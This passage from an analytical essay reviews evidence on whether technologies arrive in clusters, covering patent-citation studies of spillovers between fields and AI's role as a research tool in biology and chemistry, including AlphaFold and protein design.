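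The program found some complicated circuits, including one that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions have the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so it had practically no chance of finding this one by luck. It succeeded by finding simpler circuits first. One that helped was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from a short list of goals chosen for building adders, the program ran for a million steps without finding even a circuit that adds two-digit binary numbers.

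New circuits arrived in bursts. Once the program had found a circuit for OR, which outputs one if either input is one, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. Arthur and Polak compare such key components to the steam engine, the transistor and the laser. In real technology, a component like this would trigger the others in its cluster.

Arthur and Polak acknowledge that engineers rarely combine components at random and have no fixed list of needs to meet. The fixed list weakens their evidence of bursts more than the random combination does. By my count, it has 87 goals, and all but three belong to nine families, such as OR with anywhere from 2 to 15 inputs. A program that finds one member of a family will soon find others. The bursts therefore resemble Schumpeter's swarms of similar products more than robots and medicines arriving together. When Arthur and Polak replaced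 the complicated goals with random functions, the program often failed to reach them.

The simulation also shows a trade-off between breadth and speed. With the short list of goals, the program found the eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-digit adder. A society that concentrates on one technology may get it much sooner but have fewer components for building others.

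### Combinations in the patent record

American patents provide a way to check how much invention is recombination. Examiners label each patent with one or more of about 160,000 codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) found that 77% of patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent patents.

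About 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes, and about 40% reused an old one. This ratio stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries. The number of codes grew as quickly as the number of patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply, while the number of new combinations continued to grow as quickly as the number of patents. Youn and colleagues conclude that once there were enough components, inventors could keep inventing almost entirely by recombining them.

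The 160,000 codes can form about 12.8 billion pairs. Nine million patents, each with a different pair, would use fewer than one in a thousand. This fits Weitzman's claim that possible ideas are plentiful, though most of the unused pairs are surely worthless, like the toothbrush that makes espresso, an example from Youn and colleagues.

The slowdown in new codes is less convincing, because the patent office applies new codes to old patents. If examiners created a code in 1950 and applied it to a patent from 1860, the record would show the technology as starting in 1860. This makes technologies appear older and probably exaggerates the slowdown. The codes also don't measure how important an invention was, and the rise in codes per patent may partly reflect more thorough labelling.

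How often inventors combine technologies from different fields is most relevant to clusters. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew all of them from one broad class. This share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then began rising around 1970 and returned to about half. So inventors combined technologies more widely in the post-war decades than they do now. But the measure is crude. The patent on recombinant DNA, which helped start the biotechnology industry, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class.

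### Inventions that several people made at once

If inventions follow once their components exist, different people should often make the same one at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Hall and Héroult, for example, independently developed the same method of making aluminium, which became practical only once dynamos had made electricity cheap. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted telephone filings to the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

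Some cases on the list are much looser. For example, the list includes the steamboat, which Claude de Jouffroy demonstrated in France in 1783 and Robert Fulton made a commercial success in New York in 1807. These were different boats, and later builders knew of earlier attempts. The list also leaves out inventions that only one person made, so it can't show how common simultaneous invention was.

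Even genuine cases of simultaneous invention don't prove that inventions are inevitable, because such cases could be common even if many possible inventions were never made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance alone would produce many simultaneous inventions. Suppose that each invention that is ready to be made attracts one successful inventor on average, and that inventors choose independently. By the Poisson distribution, about 26% of these inventions would have two or more inventors, 37% would have one, and 37% would have none.

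Some inventions came long after their components. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 from a rolled-up sheet of paper, and later used a wooden tube, which people had been able to make for thousands of years. Shared demand can also explain some simultaneous inventions. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. The evidence suggests that having the components makes an invention possible and often likely, but that its date can still vary a great deal.

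### AI as a searcher of combinations

In Weitzman's model, better guesses about which combinations will work are as useful as more tests. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl developed this idea in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018). In their model, a researcher who can draw on *A* ideas faces *Z* = 2*ᴬ* possible combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to

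(*Z*^*θ* − 1)/*θ*,

where *θ* measures how well the researcher can find the valuable ones. As *θ* approaches zero, this expression approaches the logarithm of *Z*, which is proportional to *A*. Doubling the ideas then only doubles the discoveries, as in some ordinary models of growth. If *θ* is 0.1, going from 20 ideas to 40 multiplies discoveries by 5, and going from 40 to 80 multiplies them by another 17. AI could raise *θ* by predicting which combinations are promising. It could also help each researcher draw on more ideas.

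A permanently higher *θ* would eventually cause explosive growth, but this seems too optimistic because better predictions can only help so much. In the earlier example, one pair in five worked, so even perfect predictions would yield only five times as many components from the same number of tests. If one pair in 10,000 worked, as may be more typical of searches for drugs or materials, the gain could be as much as 10,000-fold. After that, only more or cheaper tests would help. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl recognise this problem in a later model (2023), where much of the benefit of AI may be lost without heavy investment in testing. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth makes a similar complaint about science policy, borrowing a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

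Evidence also suggests that researchers who use AI study a smaller range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The advantage remained when Hao, Xu and colleagues compared researchers with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

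Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to place each paper's title and abstract in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI is easiest to use where there is already a lot of data.

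The 4.63% difference is small, and since only 0.75% of the papers used AI, it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The AI papers may also look alike partly because their abstracts describe similar methods. However, Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, and that the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Most of the AI papers used methods older than today's language models, though early results for language models were similar.

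These findings suggest a gap in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, in which AI improves the search for combinations in general. If AI instead helps mainly where data are plentiful, it will find combinations within well-studied fields sooner than combinations that join distant fields. Different technologies would then arrive further apart in time, at least until somebody collects the missing data.

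## What patent records show about one field speeding up another

Patents cite relevant earlier patents, and economists use these citations to trace how knowledge moves between fields. If a battery patent cites one on chemical coatings, they infer that knowledge flowed from coatings, the upstream field, to batteries, the downstream field.

Patent citations between fields can be counted to form a network. If battery patents make 1,000 citations to other fields and 250 of these go to coatings, the link from coatings to batteries has a weight of 0.25. The link in the other direction may be much weaker. A field that others cite heavily, but that rarely cites them, could trigger advances in those fields. Two fields with strong links both ways could accelerate each other.

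*Innovation network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) built a network of this kind from 1.8 million American patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. The patent office sorts patents into 6 categories, 36 subcategories and 484 classes. Drugs were at the edge of the network, while electrical devices and the handling of materials were near its centre. The links changed slowly. The correlation between their weights in one decade and the next was above 0.9, and over twenty years it was still above 0.8.

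Inventions mostly influence later work in their own field. One year after an invention, 62% of the citations to it come from its own class and 81% from its own category, falling to 51% and 75% after ten years. A cluster of very different technologies would depend on influence across categories, but even after a decade only a quarter of the citations come from the other five categories.

### Predicting patents from upstream activity

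Acemoglu and colleagues drew the network from the patents of 1975 to 1994 and tested it on those of 1995 to 2004. For each pair of fields, they worked out how often downstream patents cited an upstream patent one year after its invention, two years after, and so on up to ten. They then multiplied these rates by the number of recent upstream patents. The prediction for field *j* in year *t* is

*E*ⱼ(*t*) = Σₖ Σₐ *c*ⱼₖ(*a*) *P*ₖ(*t* − *a*),

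where *P*ₖ is the number of patents in upstream field *k* and *c*ⱼₖ(*a*) is the citation rate after *a* years. If an upstream field produced 1,000 patents in 1990, and its patents usually attracted 0.03 citations each from the downstream field in their seventh year, they add 30 to the prediction for 1997. The main version leaves out a field's own earlier patents, because a field can grow for many years running without any help from outside.

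The patent subcategories for chemical coatings and for nuclear and X-ray technology illustrate the idea. They had similar numbers of patents in 1975–84. Coatings took about a quarter of its outside knowledge from miscellaneous chemistry, and nuclear and X-ray technology took about the same share from electrical measuring and testing. Miscellaneous chemistry grew much more than electrical measuring and testing in 1985–94. In the decade after 1995, coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

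Across all 36 subcategories, the predictions explained about 55% of the variation in patenting, a figure helped by the fact that big fields tend to stay big. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore subtracted each field's average and each year's average to test whether a field patents more than usual after its upstream fields have done so. The coefficient was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.17, so a prediction 10% above normal went with about 8.5% more patents than normal. In this stricter test, the predictions explained 14% of the variation.

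The response was much smaller in narrower classes, at 3% to 4% for a 10% rise in the prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues also added up each class's patents over the whole decade and allowed for how many it had in the decade before. The table shows how the response changed with the comparison they made:

| Comparison | Extra patents when upstream activity predicts 10% more |
|---|---|
| 353 classes with at least 5 patents a year | 3.5% |
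| 175 classes with at least 50 patents a year | 2.7% |
| The 353 classes, compared only within categories | 1.9% |
| The 353 classes, explaining growth instead of totals | 1.0% |

Comparing classes only within their own category cuts the response almost in half, so part of the original result came from some categories growing faster than others, which could have many causes. The last row comes closest to measuring whether one field *speeds up* another, and it has the weakest response. Doubling the upstream stimulus would raise patenting by 7% using the last row's figure, compared with 27% using the first row's.

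Growing demand could produce the same pattern. If people wanted more mobile phones, inventors would patent more phones and more phone components, even if neither had helped the other. Acemoglu and colleagues checked this by predicting each field's patents from the activity of its downstream fields instead. A surge in demand should make those predictions work too, but the researchers found that the upstream links played the central role. This is good evidence against a simple demand explanation, but weaker evidence against a common cause that affects the upstream field first.

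Spillovers also came mainly from each patent class's most important upstream sources. When Acemoglu and colleagues grouped these sources by importance, a 10% greater stimulus from the top ten was associated with 3% more patents. The next ten sources, and all those beyond them, had no statistically detectable effect. Still, 46% of the citations to the top ten went outside the citing class's own category, so the top sources were not always similar technologies. Apparently, a distant field can help if inventors build on it directly, but it helps hardly at all by adding to a general stock of knowledge.

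The results held up when Acemoglu and colleagues dropped any one subcategory, but they depended on keeping at least some computing and communication fields. The test period included the spread of the internet, so the results may mostly reflect how computing affected neighbouring fields in one exceptional decade. That makes the study a useful example for anyone interested in AI, but a poor basis for a general law about technologies.

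### Growth rates that depend on one another

It is easier to predict how many patents a field will have than how quickly the number will grow. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tried to predict growth, using 9.83 million American patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields. In their model, field *i* adds to its stock of knowledge, *K*ᵢ, at the rate

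d*K*ᵢ/d*t* = *θ*ᵢ *R*ᵢ^*α* Πⱼ *K*ⱼ^(*βW*ᵢⱼ).

Here *R*ᵢ is research effort in field *i*, *θ*ᵢ is how productive that effort is, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of field *i*'s citations, including those to itself, that go to field *j*. The exponent *α* measures how much new knowledge depends on effort, and *β* measures how much it depends on existing knowledge.

Dividing both sides by *K*ᵢ gives the field's growth rate, *g*ᵢ. If research effort grows at a constant rate *λ*ᵢ, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

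(d*g*ᵢ/d*t*)/*g*ᵢ = *αλ*ᵢ + *β* Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ − *g*ᵢ.

The first two terms push growth up, through more research and through more knowledge to build on. The last pulls it down, because the same amount of new knowledge is a smaller share of a larger stock. Growth is steady when the two sides balance:

*g*ᵢ = *αλ*ᵢ + *β* Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two fields that each draw half their knowledge from themselves and half from the other. They set *α* and *β* to 0.5, and let research grow by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second. The equations are then

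*g*₁ = 1% + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂) and *g*₂ = 2.5% + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂).

Adding them gives *g*₁ + *g*₂ = 7%, so the first field grows by 2.75% a year and the second by 4.25%. If research growth in the first field doubles to 4%, the sum rises to 9%. The table compares this with two fields that have no links:

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| No links, before | 2% | 5% |
| No links, after | 4% | 5% |
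| Links, before | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Links, after | 4.25% | 4.75% |

The two growth rates rise by a combined two percentage points with or without links between the fields. With links, a quarter of that gain goes to the second field, even though its own research has not changed. The links also bring the two growth rates closer together, which is consistent with clustering. But each field moves from one steady growth rate to a higher one rather than accelerating indefinitely.

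How much the links matter depends on *β*, which Pichler and colleagues estimated at 0.85 from growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. If research contributed one more percentage point to growth in every field at once, growth would eventually rise by 1/(1 − *β*) points, or about 7 points if *β* is 0.85 and 17 if it is 0.94. If *β* were above 1, growth would keep rising without limit. Taken at face value, the estimates are just below that threshold.

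These figures are probably too high. The estimate compares growth in each field with growth in its neighbours over the same years, and the main equation has a constant for each field but none for each year. If patenting rose and fell everywhere at once because the economy or the patent office's budget did, a *β* of 1 would fit the data perfectly even if no field affected any other. The estimate also includes the effect of each field's own past work, not just that of its neighbours.

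Pichler and colleagues also ran a check that avoids the problem of ups and downs shared by all fields. They compared fields within each year and found that those with fast-growing neighbours tended to grow faster themselves. The correlation was stronger over ten years than over one. They then kept each field's link weights but attached them to randomly chosen fields, repeating this 1,000 times, and the correlation fell to around zero. So the correlation depends on which fields a technology draws on, and a boom that lifts every field equally can't explain that.

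They also tested the model by using data up to 2002 to forecast each field's patents from 2003 to 2017. They then compared these forecasts with ordinary ones based on the field's own past.

| Forecast | Average reduction in error | Fields with better forecasts | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' later growth known | 28% | 86% | 69% | 6% |
| Nothing known after 2002 | 20% | 63% | 41% | 18% |

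The reductions are in percentage points of the actual number of patents, so an error of 70% would shrink to 42% in the first case and 50% in the second. The first case is not a real forecast, because it relies on knowing how a field's neighbours had done. The gain peaked at about 63% for 2009, when that knowledge would also have revealed the financial crisis.

The second case is a fairer test, and a 20-point gain from information available at the time is substantial. But the gain comes partly from averaging each field's usual growth with that of its neighbours, and averaging several noisy numbers often improves a forecast whether or not the fields influence each other. For more than a third of the fields, the forecasts were no better with the network than without it.

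### Fields that sustain one another

Neither study shows how often influence runs in a circle. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for such circles using data on where companies invent rather than citations. They assigned the patents of about 500,000 firms to more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They drew a link from one field to another if regions that specialised in the first went on to specialise in the second a year later more often than in 1,000 randomised versions of the data.

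They then searched for an autocatalytic set, a group of fields in which each receives a link from at least one other member. The term comes from the chemistry of early life. Fields in the core of the set lie on closed loops, so their influence eventually returns to them. Fields on the periphery receive links from the core but have none leading back to it. As in the toy model of AI and robotics, growth becomes exponential only if there is a loop.

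In the early 1980s, the core consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and contained about 10% of patents. By 2010, it contained about half of the 121 fields and almost 80% of patents. Every field of electricity had joined it, while textiles and paper were almost always outside it. There were about as many links between the broad sections of technology as within them, which suggests a wider reach than Acemoglu and colleagues found.

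This is the most direct evidence of mutual acceleration in the patent record, but the method may find loops that do not exist. A region that specialises in engines one year probably does so the next. If engine makers and gearbox makers tend to settle in the same places, the test is likely to find links in both directions, which form a loop even if neither group has learned anything from the other. The set may also have grown partly because later years have more patents, which make weak links easier to detect.

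Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues, in *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, used a different kind of model, in which each success makes later successes more likely both in its own category and in others. A patent counts as a success in a category if later patents there cite it unusually often. Using patents from 1980 to 2018, they estimated the strength of interaction between categories at 0.643, which is clearly positive but below the model's maximum. In their model, the share of patents that count as successes falls as patents accumulate, and categories move together less over time. By contrast, Pichler and colleagues found that growth in neighbouring fields became more correlated over the decades. Both could be right, because the first study tracks highly cited patents in a few very broad categories, while the second tracks all patents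 in hundreds of narrow ones.

### Similar words instead of citations

Citations miss any influence that nobody wrote down. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2025) therefore compares the words in the abstracts of 6.5 million American patents from 1976 to 2021. It gives rare words more weight, as Kelly and colleagues did, and scores how similar each pair of the 128 fields is. A field's exposure to its neighbours is the sum of their patents, each weighted by the similarity between the two fields and by the citations the patent later received.

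A 10% rise in this exposure went with about 5% more innovation in the field over the long run. Citation links had a separate and smaller effect of about 1%. But the size of the text effect depended heavily on what else Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues allowed for:

| Version | Text effect | Citation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 0.541 | 0.107 |
| Allowing for shared shocks that affect fields differently | 0.218 | 0.026 |
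| Allowing for the field's own past patents, inventors and firms | 0.117 | 0.009 |
| Random similarity scores | −0.115 | 0.165 |

The second row matters most for the question of cause because it allows for shared shocks, which are common causes, such as a trade boom, that can affect some fields more than others. This correction removes about three-fifths of the text effect. The rest is still statistically significant, so shared shocks of this kind do not explain all of it. The correction could even remove too much, because if cheaper computing really did speed up most fields, the method would subtract some of that effect as a shared shock.

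For each field, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues also found the year in which its neighbours' innovation jumped most and followed the field for the next ten years. Over the whole record, the field's own innovation showed no systematic change. But from 1995 on, a jump among the neighbours raised it within five years, after which the effect faded. An improvement in the field's position in the network, such as links to more fields, took more than five years to have an effect, but that effect lasted longer. Only 4 of the 128 fields had their jump in the same year, so a single economy-wide event probably doesn't explain this. When they measured the jump with citations instead of text, however, they found no response.

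A response within five years would be quick enough for one advance to help another arrive in the same decade. The evidence would be stronger if this response appeared in more than one period and with more than one measure. Similar wording in two fields' patents also doesn't show which field's engineers learned from the other's. For example, patents on jet engines and wind turbines both describe blades and airflow.

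### Fast and slow fields

Technologies seem to improve at different rates, whereas we would expect broadly similar rates among neighbouring fields if they pulled each other along. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divides American patents into 1,757 technologies, each of which serves one function using one body of knowledge, and estimates how quickly each improves. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates run from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216% a year for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Those that improve faster than computer chips are mostly software and algorithms.

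A technology that improves 2% a year takes 35 years to become twice as good. At 25% a year it takes about three years, and at 216% about seven months. Over a decade, a technology improving at 2% a year becomes 22% better, while one improving at 25% becomes more than nine times as good.

Singh and colleagues inferred most of these rates from how central a technology's patents are in the citation network. Earlier work had measured improvement directly for only 30 technologies, which together account for less than 15% of all patents, and the method worked for those 30. The estimates can't serve as independent evidence that well-connected fields improve faster, because the method assumes they do. The highest figures also call for some scepticism, since improvement of 216% a year would make a technology about 100,000 times better in ten years, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a system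 that exchanges information.

Even so, the contrast between slow and fast technologies is too large to be an artefact, and directly measured rates of improvement in things like batteries and chips also differ widely. The most likely way to reconcile this contrast with Pichler and colleagues' results is that more patents do not mean faster improvement. MIT News reports that the number of patents in an area was a poor guide to how quickly it improved. An advance in computing might lead to thousands of new patents on hair removal without making hair removal much better, and studies that count patents would still record a large spillover.

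### Whether upstream progress is the cause

All of these studies find that linked fields move together, and several find that the upstream field moves first. Either could happen without one field helping the other. Between 1998 and 2003, for example, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research. That money supported work on genes, drugs and medical instruments, which cite one another heavily. Subtracting each year's average would not remove the effect of this funding, because the money went to only some fields. If genetic research turned into patents sooner than drug research did, genetic patents would also rise first, even if they did nothing to help drug research.

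Changes in patent law, which may have inflated Kelly and colleagues' third wave, also matter here. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that American courts also came to allow patents on business methods and financial products. The decision allowing business-method patents came in 1998, in the middle of Acemoglu and colleagues' test period. Many of these patents described ways of doing business on a computer, so they cited computing. Part of the apparent spillover from computing may therefore be due to the change in law, which is a problem for Acemoglu and colleagues' result because it depends on keeping computing fields in the data.

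Citations are also an imperfect record of what inventors knew. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that examiners had added about 40% of the citations in recent American patents. An examiner's citation can still identify a real technical connection, but the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Examiners specialise, so they may find relevant patents more easily within their own area, which would make spillovers look more local than they are. Some applicants leave out patents that would weaken their claims, and citing habits differ between industries. If these errors were random, they would mostly hide real links, so they give more reason to doubt the network's measured structure than its existence.

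Evidence from outside the patent record points the same way. Josef Taalbi studied innovations that Swedish firms sold to other industries. According to Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues, existing links between industries explained about 30% of the variation in new ones, and direct links mattered more than indirect ones. A 1956 antitrust settlement provides something close to an experiment. It required the Bell telephone company to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, mainly outside telecommunications. Because no surge in demand had prompted the change, this is better evidence of cause than any correlation between fields. But the patents were unusually important, and the case shows the effect of easier access to old knowledge, not of a faster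 supply of new knowledge.

The last difficulty, which Pichler and colleagues acknowledge, is that they treat the list of fields as fixed and so ignore the emergence of breakthrough technologies. Patent offices apply new codes to old patents, so even the forecasts from 2002 use categories that date from 2013. The fixed list matters a great deal for clusters because a basic innovation often starts a new field, which cannot appear in the network until examiners give it a code. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as being about normal science, and leave open whether large leaps behave in the same way. These studies measure the flow of ordinary improvements between established fields, which may well be a poor guide to when the next breakthrough on the scale of the transistor will arrive.

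### How widely AI patents have spread

The US Patent and Trademark Office reported in *Inventing AI* (2020) that AI patents appeared in 9% of its technology subclasses in 1976 and in more than 42% by 2018. AI's share of all patent applications rose from 9% in 2002 to nearly 16% in 2018. The office defined AI broadly, including planning and control software as well as machine learning, so an AI researcher would see some of these patents as ordinary automation.

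The spread across subclasses also shows less than it seems to, because a subclass counts if it has even one AI patent. If AI patents fell on subclasses at random, a sixfold increase in their number would be enough to raise the share of subclasses with at least one from 9% to 42%. The number of patents the office granted each year more than quadrupled between 1976 and 2018, and AI's share of them also grew. AI may therefore have reached more fields mainly because there were more AI patents.

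Recent patent counts show that this growth has continued. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023. Inventions in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or molecules, cover a wide range of uses for such a young technology. In 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, counted about 54,000 of them from 2014 to 2023. About 5,300 concerned the life sciences, and manufacturing and transport had more than 2,000 each. Most of the inventions, however, dealt with images, video, text and speech, and only about 1,500 worked with molecules, genes or proteins.

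Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how such growth might affect downstream fields. Suppose AI supplies a fifth of the outside knowledge a field builds on, and AI patents rise tenfold while everything else stays the same. The upstream stimulus would then be 2.8 times as large. Their main estimate for narrow classes implies that the field would produce about 43% more patents over a decade, while their estimate for growth implies about 11% more. Either increase would be welcome but far from explosive, and most fields probably draw much less than a fifth of their outside knowledge from AI.

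This estimate could be far too low, because it covers only what inventors learn from AI patents. A chemist who uses an AI system to choose the next experiment has little reason to cite a patent on that system, just as an inventor who uses a standard motor has little reason to cite a patent on the motor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, so the patent on the resulting drug would name only the chemist. If AI speeds up other fields mainly by doing research in them, patent citations won't reflect most of the effect. Laboratories that already use AI are a better source of evidence.

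## AI as a research tool in biology, chemistry and materials science

Researchers who use AI to read papers, design molecules or analyse results are using it as a method of inventing, a tool that raises the output of research. The economist Zvi Griliches used the phrase in 1957 to describe hybrid corn, because breeders had found a general procedure for producing new varieties suited to each region's soil and climate. Most methods of inventing serve one field, but lenses, through microscopes and telescopes, led to centuries of discoveries in sciences with little else in common.

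Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that AI might do more for the economy as a general method of inventing than by making existing production more efficient. They distinguished robotics, which mainly automates tasks, from deep learning, in which a neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data. An electric motor helps inventors mainly as a component to build with, whereas deep learning could help them whatever they are building. AI could therefore trigger inventions in an unusually wide range of fields.

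A single improvement in research tools speeds up progress only temporarily. In the chip industry, each doubling of density took about 15% more researchers than the last. If a new tool had doubled what each researcher achieved, growth in density would have jumped from 35% to 70% a year, then drifted back towards 35% as the remaining problems got harder. The industry would have ended up about five doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been, or ten years of progress at the usual rate, and would have gained about three of those doublings in the first decade. For growth to stay higher, the tool has to keep improving, as AI has so far.

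### Which stages of a project AI speeds up

Most laboratory projects pass through similar stages. In drug research, they look like this:

| Stage | What researchers do | What AI contributes now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Pick a protein to target | Searches papers and genetic data for candidates |
| Designing | Find a molecule that acts on the protein | Proposes molecules and predicts how they will bind |
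| Making | Synthesise the molecule | Suggests recipes, which robots can sometimes follow |
| Testing | Try it on cells, animals and patients | Helps to plan experiments and analyse results |
| Approval | Persuade a regulator that it is safe and works | Drafts documents |

AI helps most with choosing and designing, and with the desk work in the later stages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) sorts about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI models by field and task. The table compares these sessions with how scientists divide their research time. Claude Code is the version of Claude that writes and runs programs. The figures come from Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

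| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Scientists spend more research time gathering data than on any other activity in the table, but they use AI for it least, particularly when it involves physical work such as collecting biochemical samples. The sample covers only individual subscriptions, so it probably misses much of drug companies' AI use. Scientists also use OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

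The clearest evidence that work is accumulating at the experimental stage comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

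These answers may be unreliable. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI models have improved a lot since then, but 46% of the scientists who saved time still spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced.

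Weitzman's model predicts a growing backlog of untested hypotheses once ideas outnumber the tests that people can afford. The backlog doesn't necessarily mean that discoveries are being lost, because a hypothesis that took a minute to generate may not be worth testing. It matters more if AI can also identify good hypotheses.

### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind made public in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, called amino acids. The shape reveals how a protein works and where a drug might attach to it. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). Researchers had worked out about 130,000 shapes in fifty years, and AlphaFold's free database soon offered more than 200 million predictions.

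Researchers kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein counted the structures submitted to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, and found no decline up to early 2024. Over 60% of the structures near the end of that period relied on data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

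AlphaFold changed one step in determining a protein's structure by experiment. In the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and then work out which structure could have produced the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein or, now, from AlphaFold's prediction. Before AlphaFold, they started from a similar structure for just under half of the proteins with no known relative in the archive. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. But researchers still had to grow the crystal and take it to an X-ray facility, which may be why the total number of structures barely changed.

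Biologists also have good reasons to want experimental structures. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need its shape with a particular drug attached.

AlphaFold had a larger effect on the scientists who use structures. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that didn't, for which AlphaFold's predictions added much more. In the years after AlphaFold's release, basic research on the proteins without structures rose 16% to 25% relative to the others, and 35% to 40% in 2024. AlphaFold probably caused the change, because research on the two groups had followed similar trends before the release and papers on the proteins without structures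 were more likely to cite AlphaFold.

We can't tell from this comparison whether biology as a whole sped up. The solved proteins made up 8% of the sample but had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the two groups started with similar total numbers of papers. A relative rise of 22% could therefore come from about 10% more papers on the unsolved proteins and 10% fewer on the solved ones, with no increase in the total. That shift would still be valuable, because it would spread research over more of biology.

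Hill and Stein found no sign of a similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by counting tests of how small molecules act on each protein. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. Still, the result makes sense, because a company has little reason to look for a drug against a protein until somebody has shown that the protein matters in a disease. Researchers usually show that through experiments on cells and animals, which AlphaFold does not replace.

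A second study seems to contradict the first. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. Google DeepMind supported the study, which the Innovation Growth Lab carried out and describes as independent. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that productive researchers adopted AlphaFold sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar records, but matching can miss differences such as who had just won a large grant. Even by their estimates, AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite their work, about the same increase as for other recent advances in structural biology.

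### Designing proteins and genomes

Since AlphaFold, AI has moved from predicting the structures of existing proteins to designing new ones. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as an antibody does. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that this has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Two of the company's general-purpose models designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked. At those rates, a laboratory that tests ten designs has at least a 90% chance of finding a binder, if the designs succeed or fail independently.

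A protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a drug. It may have no useful effect, break down in the blood or provoke the immune system. AI has made candidate proteins much more likely to pass the cheap early tests, but people still have to run the expensive later ones.

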